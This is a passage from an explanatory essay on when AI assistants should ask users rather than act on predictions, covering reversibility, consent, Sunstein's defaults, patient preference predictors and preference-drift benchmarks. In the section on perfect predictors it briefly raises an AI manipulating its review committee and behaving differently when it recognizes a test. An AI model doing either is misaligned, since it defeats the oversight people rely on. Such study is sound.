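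An assistant can also mistake silence for approval. Suppose it books the cheap ticket for everyone, but 40% of travellers wanted the direct flight and only half of those notice and object. The remaining 80% of travellers say nothing, though a quarter of them wanted the direct flight. If the assistant records each silence as a preference for cheap fares, it will book the wrong ticket for those travellers again.

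Acting first and relying on correction probably suits experts better than beginners, who may not recognize a poor result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how well each user understood the task. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

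### Actions that cannot be undone

A cancel button doesn't make an action fully reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A cancelled flight can easily fail the second condition, because the airline has to agree. An email telling a client when the traveller will land fails the third, because deleting it doesn't make the client forget.

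Undoing an action can also cause new damage. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the original file deletes the colleague's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a method that merged the versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs but did not resolve overlapping ones.

The two researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the safest class, mostly tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are provisional. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Designers who want agents to act freely on reversible steps may therefore disagree about which steps are reversible.

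*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent built on this distinction. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks for approval before any "always" action, takes "never" actions without asking, and uses a language model to judge the "maybe" actions. Asking before every irreversible action is more cautious than the formula requires. At a justified 95% confidence, for example, asking isn't worthwhile even when the ticket is non-refundable. If the assistant does ask, it should present both tickets rather than ask for approval of one.

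The order of actions matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that are asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancel first, then find that no suitable seat is available and report that they can't complete the task, which leaves the traveller without a flight. The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but in this example an agent could avoid the problem by checking for a seat before cancelling.

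### Work built on a wrong guess

Even a reversible mistake becomes harder to correct once other work depends on it. Suppose the assistant has also booked a hotel check-in, an airport transfer, a dinner and a meeting around the cheap flight's arrival time. If each costs 0.5 to change, the cost of correcting the flight rises from 1 to 3. Asking first would then be better if the question cost less than 1.2, even for a traveller who notices every mistake.

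Zhou and colleagues divide the time a correction takes into confirming whether the result is right, finding the first wrong step, telling the agent how to fix it, and waiting while it redoes the work. They used this to calculate when an agent should pause for the user to check its progress. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, with errors planted in most trials. Pausing at the calculated points took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Pausing saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late.

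The simulated agents got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes a ten-step task correctly only 35% of the time, but this rises to 90% if it is right 99% of the time at each step, so a more reliable agent would need fewer pauses. The planted errors were also clear mistakes, such as using the wrong ingredient in a cooking game. Checking might help less when the error concerns an unstated preference.

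Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in real programming sessions remained in the version users saved. The agents rewrote some of the rest, and people replaced or deleted the remainder. Some of this effort was wasted, but a discarded draft can also help a developer decide what they want.

Trial and error becomes impractical when each attempt takes hours. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals write instructions for long projects, once for an AI system and once for a human colleague. They wanted the AI to question unclear goals before starting, although they did not run the projects. The paper suggests that the system first produce a rough draft to help people discover what they want. For the Lisbon trip, this could be a provisional itinerary with nothing booked, which would let the traveller object to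 the stopover while it is still easy to change.

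## Asking because the decision belongs to the person

The first four views treat asking as a way to get information, so they would give an assistant no reason to ask if it already knew which Lisbon ticket the traveller would pick. The fifth view is that some decisions belong to the person, so an assistant should ask about them even when it can predict the answer.

### The perfect predictor

An argument against this view has come up in online debate about how people should oversee advanced AI. Suppose a committee reviews an AI system's proposals. The committee is a physical system, so a good enough predictor could work out its verdict from the text of a proposal and the date of the meeting. The AI system could then use the predicted verdict as feedback, and the committee wouldn't need to meet.

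Supporters of this argument add that a real meeting could be worse than a predicted one, because it gives the system a chance to manipulate the members. People's answers also depend on what they have recently read and how someone frames the options. A good predictor could account for this by predicting their answers to many wordings.

One reply is that someone has to establish that the predictions are accurate, and only people's real answers can do that. If a predictor gets all of *n* randomly chosen test cases right, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 answers, all predicted correctly. A traveller who books two flights a month would need more than twelve years to give that many answers. Pooling many travellers' answers is quicker, but it measures average accuracy, and Wu and colleagues'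 data-sharing predictor was far more accurate for some people than for others. Old tests also become less reliable as people change, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

This reply justifies spot checks, such as asking about one in twenty of the decisions the assistant is sure of, but not asking every time. The case for asking also weakens as the predictor passes more checks. Someone who thinks an assistant should always ask before it sends out a person's medical records needs a different reason.

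### The argument from authority

That reason is that a predicted yes is not consent. The argument has four premises:

1. People have authority over some decisions, which means that others may act only if the person has chosen the action or has let someone else choose.
2. A correct prediction that the person would choose an action is neither a choice by that person nor permission for someone else to choose.
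3. An assistant that relies only on a prediction therefore acts without authority, even if the prediction is correct.
4. If the person has neither decided nor delegated the decision, and the assistant can reach them, it can get that authority only by asking.

It follows that the assistant should ask however confident it is, unless something more important prevents it, such as an emergency.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A defender of the perfect predictor can say that people's authority matters only because they usually know best what they want, so a system that knows equally well can act for them. But suppose a neighbour takes someone's car for the afternoon, correctly predicting that the owner would have agreed. Many owners would still feel wronged. Few people would feel wronged if a colleague borrowed a pen in the same way, perhaps because colleagues share an understanding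 that pens are free to borrow, or because authority over a pen is too trivial to matter. Either way, the argument doesn't support asking about everything.

The fourth premise also limits the argument, because a request is already a kind of delegation. Someone who says "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" has authorized the assistant to buy a ticket, and probably either of the two tickets, but not to open a credit card in their name to get a discount.

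### Consent, responsibility and choosing for oneself

People can accept the argument for three different reasons. One is consent. Suppose the airline gives extra legroom to passengers with certain medical conditions, and the assistant is 99% sure that the traveller would agree to share their health records with the airline. If the assistant asks, the traveller learns what is about to happen and can refuse, or agree to send only a doctor's letter. If it relies on the prediction, the traveller may never find out that the airline has the records. In Wu and colleagues' study, some participants who wanted the assistant to ask again next time may have been unsure what they would say, but others may have known and still wanted to decide for themselves.

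An assistant should also ask so that it is clear who made a decision and is responsible for it. If an assistant signs a contract because it correctly predicts that a manager would approve, the company has a contract that no person decided to sign. If the deal goes badly, the manager can truthfully deny having agreed to it. But asking can also shift the blame to someone who had no real control. Claude Code users approved nearly every request to perform a single action, and such an approval doesn't show that anyone thought about it. Asking makes people responsible only if they have enough information and time to refuse.

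The last reason to ask is the value of choosing for oneself. A perfect predictor could buy a traveller's partner the same present the traveller would have picked, but the partner might reasonably value it less than one the traveller chose. Better prediction also doesn't resolve some hard choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people sometimes face options they cannot rank, such as a job in Lisbon and a life near an ailing parent. In their view, a good assistant stays neutral and helps the person make an informed choice, without pretending to know which option is better. A predictor might correctly forecast that the person will take the job, but that wouldn't show that the job is the better option, and the person would still have to commit to one life or the other.

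People can satisfy some of these grounds in advance, so it matters which one someone relies on. The traveller can give standing permission to send a doctor's letter to airlines. The manager can let the assistant sign contracts worth up to $500 and accept responsibility for that policy. But someone who wants to choose a present themselves can't delegate the choice.

### When people would rather not choose

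People also have authority to leave a decision to someone else. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argues that people often want to do this because they have limited attention, lack information or distrust their own biases. Many would rather have a trusted institution make choices about their health care or pension, and may pay for the service.

Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, compares asking people to choose with setting a default, which is what happens if they do nothing. A default can be general, meaning the same for everyone, or personalized, meaning fitted to the individual. The table applies this comparison to the flight, using the conditions from *Deciding by Default* and from *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, The Regulatory Review's summary of a seminar Sunstein gave.

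| Arrangement | What the assistant does | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asks every traveller | People differ, like choosing, distrust whoever would set the default, or need to learn about the subject |
| General default | Books everyone the cheapest fare unless they object | The subject is complex or unfamiliar, and people's situations are similar |
| Personalized default | Books what each traveller's history suggests unless they object | Whoever sets the default is informed, capable and trustworthy |

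For Sunstein, the choice between these options depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors. In the flight example, where asking a question counts as a loss of 1, booking the cheapest fare for everyone is worse than asking if 60% of travellers want it, but better if 90% do. With the 60–40 split, a wrong ticket loses 6.8 on average, so a personalized default that is equally accurate for both groups is better than asking if it is right more than about 85% of the time.

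This is close to the value-of-information rule, and it gives no separate weight to authority. But Sunstein also makes a point about authority itself, that an institution overrides what a person wants when it insists on an answer they would rather not give. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. It is mild if people can decline and get a default, and more serious if they can't. A traveller who has told the assistant "you pick" and then gets a compulsory question about fares has reason to complain, and someone who believes in the traveller's authority should agree.

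Sunstein's argument also covers people who have never said that they don't want to choose but would say so if asked. This raises the disagreement over prediction again, because predicting that someone would delegate a choice doesn't mean they have delegated it, just as predicting that they would say yes doesn't mean they have consented. But asking people every time whether they want to be asked would be absurd. A sensible compromise is to ask once, in general terms, for instance whether the assistant may choose any fare under $300. Until the person answers, the assistant could rely on predictions for small matters and ask about large ones.

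For some decisions, saving people effort and avoiding mistakes do not seem to be enough. Harvard Law School's *Choosing Not to Choose*, a description of Sunstein's later book of the same name, considers whether people could be defaulted into voting for the parties they predictably support. If the predictions were perfect, this would save everyone a trip to the polling station and record every vote correctly. Most people would probably still object, perhaps partly because they fear fraud, but an election also gets its authority from people casting the votes. Citizens who never had to decide might also stop thinking about politics, and eventually they would have no real opinions to predict.

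### Patients who cannot answer

Some people can't be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain went without oxygen when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

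Doctors usually turn to relatives in such cases. In many countries, relatives are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. But *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong about a third of the time. According to Earp and colleagues, relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Many also find the responsibility distressing.

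In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, education, religion and marital status. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate what treatment they would most likely have wanted.

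*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares this with a problem in law. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert, 900 of them climbed the fence without paying, and the organizer sues one attendee picked at random. That person is 90% likely to have climbed the fence, yet many people think a court shouldn't find against them on this evidence alone, because the figure would be the same for someone who had paid. Similarly, if the predictor finds that 90% of young women like S would refuse further feeding, it will give the same figure for the 10% who would want it.

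Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks bare statistics are a serious problem in court should also worry about them in hospital, and that anyone who can explain the problem away in one place should do so in the other. But a court that rejects the statistic can dismiss the claim and leave everyone where they were, whereas a hospital has to either continue feeding S or stop. If the hospital ignores the statistic, it will probably rely on a relative's guess. That makes the objection to bare statistics weaker in medicine, at least when the relatives know little or disagree.

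Earp and colleagues respond to this objection with their own proposal, which uses evidence about the individual. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as the patient's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, with permission. The model might then predict that S would have wanted the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not. It would also predict how she would want the decision made. A patient might prefer to leave it to their husband, for example, even if a computer would guess better, and in that case the husband has an authority that the computer lacks.

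Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to more than a dozen critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They had not yet finished a detailed prototype, but two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had helped build a similar predictor with different methods. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is at least as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be. Earp and colleagues suggest that interviews might raise accuracy to about 85%, citing the study that used two-hour interviews to predict people's survey answers. That figure is too generous, because it measures the model's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The model got nearer 70% of the answers right.

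Nobody can check such a prediction against the patient's real answer, because the patient may die, and one who recovers may have changed. Researchers can test the predictor indirectly, on healthy people given hypothetical cases or on people close to losing capacity. Other critics worry that families will find it hard to go against a number that seems to settle the question. Earp and colleagues respond that using the predictor should normally be optional, and that relatives and medical staff should remain responsible for the decision.

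### Predicting when asking is possible

The patient predictor's defenders propose it for people who have lost the capacity to decide, so it isn't a precedent for assistants that predict instead of asking. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states that doctors treating adults who can still decide should be guided by what the patient wants. However accurate the predictor was, a doctor who used it to decide on surgery for a patient who was awake and able to answer would miss the point of consent.

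*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy that help to explain this. The first is sovereignty, which people exercise by understanding the options, forming a decision and expressing it. Neither a prediction nor a relative's decision helps them do that. The second is authenticity, which a decision respects if it fits the person's preferences, and a prediction can help with this. S can't exercise sovereignty, so authenticity is the most that anyone can offer. A traveller who is awake can have both, but an assistant that relies on a prediction gives them authenticity at most.

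*Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Brudney's criticism of asking what treatment a patient would choose, which he calls the Hypothetical Question. A choice that a patient would have made doesn't obviously have the same authority as one they did make. The question is tempting because a competent patient's actual choice settles which treatment to give.

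A concession in Earp and colleagues' 2026 reply supports this distinction. They don't want their predictor to reproduce whatever the patient would have said. If a patient used to refuse injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, they think the predictor should discount the fear and rely on the patient's deeper values. That may be reasonable when the patient is unconscious, but doctors would ordinarily have to respect the same refusal from a patient who could decide. Likewise, an assistant that overruled a traveller's fear of small planes would be taking over the traveller's decision.

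The traveller who is asleep when the $140 fare appears is briefly as unreachable as the patient, so a prediction is better than nothing. But this doesn't justify predicting if the assistant could have asked the evening before. Prediction and asking can also be combined. Two of the critics, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, suggested that the patient predictor could draft someone's advance instructions while they are still well, for them to correct and approve. An assistant could fill in a form about travel preferences in the same way, although people may approve a plausible draft without reading it closely.

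### Which decisions the view covers

Because the decision belongs to the person, an assistant has a reason to ask before going beyond what they have delegated, whether by sharing their private information, spending more than they agreed to, or making a promise in their name. It also has a reason to ask when the person will have to answer for the decision, or when choosing is part of what makes the result worthwhile. These reasons hold even if the assistant is 99% confident of what the person would choose. They aren't absolute, since an assistant may have to call an ambulance for someone who can't respond. Asking also works only if it is fairly rare, because people who have to approve everything soon stop considering what they approve.

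This reason for asking mostly doesn't apply to the choice between the two Lisbon tickets, because the traveller asked for a flight and both tickets are flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention travel planning as a case where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort, so a system can reasonably try to match their preferences. Whether to ask "cheapest or direct?" is then a matter of convenience, and the assistant can use the value-of-information rule to decide. But if the traveller had set a limit of $200, the assistant would need their agreement to buy the direct ticket for $260, even if it was certain they would say yes.

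## How much preferences change and whether systems notice

The value-of-information rule starts from what the assistant already believes, much of which comes from stored preferences. These can become outdated before the assistant uses them. A traveller who wanted the cheapest fare in January may have a better-paid job and less patience with airports by June. Whether the assistant should ask again depends on how often preferences change and whether it would notice without asking.

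### Thirteen weeks of ratings

Studies of how people change over their lives have mostly tracked broad personality traits, which reveal little about everyday preferences, such as whether someone still wants a direct flight. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed everyday preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 preferences, on topics such as food, crowds, risk and competition, on a seven-point scale. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

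An event counted as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that took place, 17.5% met this standard, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.6 points on average. The result depends heavily on how large a move must be to count.

| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five of the six ratings moved that far |
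|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Small changes in preference matter less to an assistant, because a traveller whose rating of direct flights drops from 7 to 6 will probably still want the same ticket.

The 17.5% can't all be attributed to the events, because someone whose rating went from 2 to 5 may have changed their mind or may have answered one of the surveys carelessly. Planned events that fell through would help distinguish these explanations by showing how much ratings change when nothing happens, but the estimate excludes them. It also excludes events after which only one rating or all six changed, so it may not be too high overall. Because people chose the events themselves, the figure is a poor guide to how preferences change after a redundancy or a bereavement. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in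 data annotation or AI training.

In each survey, participants also predicted the ratings they would give in later ones. If people forecast well, an assistant could ask them how long a preference is likely to last. Li and colleagues released these forecasts for other researchers to analyse but did not report how accurate they were. They cite work by the economist George Loewenstein and others on projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If that applies to flights, "I always want to fly direct" on a sign-up form is better evidence of what a person will want this year than next year.

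An Italian household survey offers a cleaner comparison because an earthquake struck in 2009, while interviews were still under way. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) compares people in the affected area who were interviewed in the weeks after the earthquake with those interviewed earlier that year. Those interviewed afterwards were significantly less patient, meaning they placed less value on money they would receive later. A comparison with people from another area showed the same pattern, and the difference persisted in 2011 and 2013. Careless answers can't easily explain a drop that appears in one group and lasts four years, so a large event can evidently cause real and lasting preference drift.

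Using an assistant can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI system became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made that choice straight afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. But it suggests that records of how much someone wants to leave to an assistant could go out of date just because the person has been using one.

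### Different answers to the same question

People also contradict themselves when nothing has obviously changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight listed characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and years of life the transplant would add. The main results cover 404 people who made 60 choices per session and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

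Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and the positions of the patients each time so that people wouldn't recognize the repeated pairs. Depending on the pair, between 6% and 20% of answers on average went against the person's usual choice. People were most consistent when seven characteristics favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the characteristics were more evenly divided. People who weighed more characteristics were also less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

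A traveller would likewise give steadier answers about paying $5 more for a direct flight than about paying $120 more. Answers are less steady when a choice is close, which is also when an assistant is most likely to ask. But a traveller who wavers because both tickets seem about equally good doesn't lose much by getting either one. Unstable answers do more harm when the traveller would care about the result but is answering in a hurry.

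People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how much their way of choosing shifted between sessions. When they trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. With a single model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points.

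Some of this was probably drift. For the least stable group, models trained on three of the four sessions predicted significantly worse as more choices separated the test data from the training data. Across all participants, models fitted to sessions further apart also agreed less, although the correlation was weak. Two weeks is a short time to look for drift, and laypeople choosing between imaginary patients may waver more than travellers choosing a ticket they will use.

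The more consistent participants tended to rely increasingly on whichever characteristic they cared about most. If they were working out what they thought, their later choices are the better guide to their preferences, but if they were getting tired and looking for a shortcut, the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

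### Why drift and unstable answers need opposite treatment

Suppose the traveller said "cheapest" last month and says "direct" today. If this is preference drift, the assistant should use the new answer and discard the old one. If it is response instability, the new answer is no more reliable than the old one, and the assistant should average all the answers it has. Averaging after drift gives weight to preferences the person has given up, while following the latest answer when responses are unstable treats every slip as a new preference.

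A fresh answer can therefore be worse than a good average of old ones. Suppose each answer matches the traveller's real preference 85% of the time, and the assistant has five answers from last year. If the errors are independent and the preference hasn't changed, the majority of the five is right about 97% of the time, compared with 85% for a single new answer. The old majority is more reliable as long as the chance that the preference has changed is below about 13%. In that range, an assistant that replaced its record with each new answer would make its bookings worse by asking.

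An assistant would do better to combine a traveller's answers with evidence about how likely their preference was to have changed. Suppose all five old answers were "cheapest" and the new one is "direct". If there was only a 2% chance that the traveller's preference had changed since the old answers, the new answer raises the probability that they now prefer direct flights to about 10%. It was most likely a slip or a one-off, so the assistant should keep its record. If they have just changed jobs and the chance was 20%, the same answer raises the probability to 59%, and the assistant should revise the record. The record is for later trips, so if the traveller asks for a direct flight today, the assistant can book it without concluding that they will want one every time.

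The independence assumption matters because, if the traveller misread the same question on the same form five times, the five answers contain little more information than one. An average of choices made on different trips is therefore more trustworthy than an average of repeated answers to the same question.

A company with many users can estimate how much of the inconsistency is drift by varying how long it waits before repeating a question. If each answer is right 85% of the time, two answers to the same question will disagree 25.5% of the time even when nobody's preference has changed. If the company finds this rate after ten minutes but 35% after six months, about one user in five must have changed. The method works less well for an individual, because an assistant rarely has enough repeated answers from one person to tell 25% from 35%.

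### When to check a stored preference

An assistant can use a rate of change to decide when a record is old enough to check. Suppose a preference changes at a constant rate *h*, so that the chance it has changed after time *t* is 1 − e^(−ht). Acting on an outdated record loses *L*, and checking costs *c*. If the traveller answers truthfully, the assistant should check before a booking once:

(1 − e^(−ht)) × L > c

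The left side is the expected loss from relying on the record. Rearranging gives the age at which a check becomes worthwhile:

t = −ln(1 − c/L) / h

In the Lisbon example, *L* is 8 if the recorded preference is "cheapest" and the traveller now wants to fly direct, because they get a ticket worth 2 instead of 10. Confirming a recorded preference ("Still the cheapest fare?") takes less thought than stating one from scratch, so let *c* be 0.5 instead of 1. If preferences change at a rate of 0.02 a month, the assistant should check after about 3.2 months.

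| Version of the example | Check after |
|---|---|
| As described | 3.2 months |
| The record says "direct", so an outdated record loses 6 | 4.4 months |
| The question costs 1 | 6.7 months |
| The answer will settle three bookings | 1.1 months |
| The traveller's answer is right 85% of the time | 10.0 months |

The rate of 0.02 is invented, so these figures only illustrate which facts matter. One answer can serve several decisions, so an assistant should check sooner with someone about to book three trips. If someone has no trip planned, the answer may never be needed, which is the usual drawback of asking in advance.

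The last row shows how response instability affects when to ask. When a record is new, a traveller who contradicts it is more likely to have answered by mistake than to have changed preference. For about the first six months, an assistant that reasons correctly would buy the cheap ticket whichever answer it heard, so asking has no value. Asking becomes worthwhile only after ten months. Checking too often is therefore wasteful even apart from the annoyance, and an assistant that takes every answer at face value will also replace some correct records with mistaken answers.

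A constant rate is also a simplification, since some people change their preferences more often than others. Suppose half of travellers never change and the other half change at a rate of 0.04 a month, so the average is still 0.02. The first check is worthwhile after about 3.3 months. A traveller who still has the same preference two years later probably belongs to the half who never change, and the assistant can then wait about 6.4 months before checking again. The assistant should therefore wait longer after each confirmation.

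But a life event is a better reason to check than the passage of time. In *HorizonBench*, 17.5% of life events met the standard for a preference change, and in those cases an average of 2.6 of the six ratings changed substantially. Any one rating therefore had roughly a 7.6% chance of changing that much after an event. If a change that large reverses the traveller's choice of ticket, the expected loss from relying on the old record is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it takes to check. At a rate of 0.02 a month, the same risk would take about four months to build up.

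That estimate is rough, because some of the changes in ratings were noise, and even a large change may not alter what someone chooses. It also applies only to preferences that the event could plausibly affect. A new job is a reason to check who pays for flights and how much time matters, but it isn't a reason to check whether the traveller is still a vegetarian. Still, an assistant that checks every July will book the wrong tickets in May and June for someone who changed jobs in April, and will bother many people whose lives haven't changed.

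### Whether models infer a change from an event

An assistant can use life events in this way only if it recognizes what they might affect. The main part of *HorizonBench* tests whether a model can work out the new preference by itself, which is harder. In one example, a user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with questions. After becoming a chief executive, she wants direct advice but never says so. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should answer directly.

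The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. Every question offers five replies that suit different preferences. If the user's preference has changed, one of the replies suits the old preference. The researchers set events to change the simulated users' preferences 15% of the time, based on their human study.

They tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on unchanged ones, as these five illustrate.

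| Model | Released | Correct, preference unchanged | Correct, preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 15.4% | 12.2% |

These scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. Li and colleagues kept only about 9% of the questions they had written, those that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. This filter removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge of what people like, which explains how GPT-5 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. A looser filter raised the average score by about 12 points.

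The difference in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences was also small, averaging 2.7 points. The models mostly struggled to find and apply any preference in a long history, whether or not it had changed. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly split among the four wrong replies. This small excess came mainly from the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. It was close to 25% in the two sets written by other models. But accuracy was lower on changed preferences in all three sets.

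A further experiment isolates the problem better by giving two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, different amounts of help with 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model read before answering | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
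| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant messages did not help, so the length of the history alone didn't explain the errors. Adding one sentence in which the user said what had changed raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference when told about the change, but often failed to infer it from the event. A paraphrase that didn't name the preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. Even with the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong, so inferring the change was only part of its difficulty.

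That sentence is roughly what a user would say if the assistant asked. The 22- and 11-point gains are therefore estimates of how much an answer would improve the assistant's choice under favourable conditions. The gain depends on the model, because a model that is better at inferring changes benefits less from being told about them.

The researchers used 60 questions to check whether people could infer the new preferences. Three people read the user's side of the conversation about the event, along with the old preference, and picked the new one from five options. The majority chose the intended answer 86.7% of the time. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew which preference to consider. They were also guessing what a story implied, not what a real person wanted. Real promotions have less predictable effects, and a new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion.

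This is a reason for an assistant to ask about someone's preferences after an event that might change them, rather than guess. An assistant can recognize that a promotion might change someone's taste in flights without knowing how. The test can't show whether models would ask, because it has them choose from five replies and gives them no chance to ask questions.

### Why searching the record can fail

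Many assistants search for the passages most similar to the current request, or consult notes they have kept, rather than rereading every past conversation. Both methods can miss a change in preferences. When the traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon, a search for similar passages will find "I always take the cheapest fare", but not a conversation about a new job in which nobody mentioned flights.

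Li and colleagues found that a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than picking the same number of passages at random. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40% and 43% with the various search methods. The note-taking models did worse than when they read the conversations themselves, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why. A model that doesn't recognize a change can't write it down, and its notes may leave out the event that would have revealed the change later.

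An assistant can reduce this problem by storing some context with each preference, such as the reason for it. If it records that a user prefers the cheapest fare because they pay for their own trips, it can recognize that the preference may no longer hold once the user joins an employer that pays for travel. Without the reason, it wouldn't know to check for a job change. A user who gives a reason with an answer therefore helps with later decisions as well as the present one.

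### Interests that last and interests that end

Simulated life events can make preferences seem more changeable than they are. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 1,554 interests that lasted long enough to follow, using more than a million records of people's social media activity, including what they liked, saved and scrolled past. Of these interests, 77% continued to be supported by the person's behaviour, 13% faded, 8% were newly growing, and about 1% were short bursts. This is evidence for relying on stored preferences most of the time.

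This evidence is limited, though. The records cover only 30 days. To protect privacy, each history in the underlying dataset is artificial, drawn from the pooled records of about ten similar users, which probably hides some changes in individuals. Feeds also show people more of what they have already looked at, which may be part of why an interest persists. And specific preferences can change while a broad interest lasts, as when someone stays interested in travel for years but changes their mind about stopovers.

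The same project tested whether assistants stop using temporary preferences once they no longer apply. For example, a traveller planning a trip to Lisbon will want restaurant tips there in the weeks beforehand, but probably not three months after coming home. The results depended strongly on how the assistant stored what it knew. GPT-5.5 used an outdated preference in 25.7% of cases when it kept a written profile that it revised as it read new activity, compared with 51.4% when it retrieved short saved facts that resembled the request. In typical failures, assistants built their answers around a cruise or a car shipment that the user had finished dealing with.

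A saved fact about planning a cruise matches a question about holidays just as well after the cruise as before it, which probably explains the second figure. A model that keeps rewriting its notes has repeated chances to drop the fact. In *HorizonBench*, however, note-taking made things worse. The difference may be that a temporary interest leaves visible evidence when it ends, whereas a chief executive's new taste in advice left none. An assistant may not need to ask about plans with a natural end, because it can save an expiry date with them.

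### Outdated records among other failures

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on food delivery, local services and travel booking for 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Some preferences appeared, disappeared or changed between tasks, and the agent had to work this out from conversations and from logs of what the user had browsed, ordered and reviewed. Some of those records were irrelevant or misleading.

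The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks on average and 33.7% in all four attempts. When the researchers gave agents the user's true preferences for each task, the average rose only from 46.0% to 51.2% for the Claude models and from 44.1% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek models. Perfect knowledge of the user's preferences would therefore have prevented fairly few of the failures. Agents often ignored a user preference they had access to, for instance by choosing the most popular restaurant.

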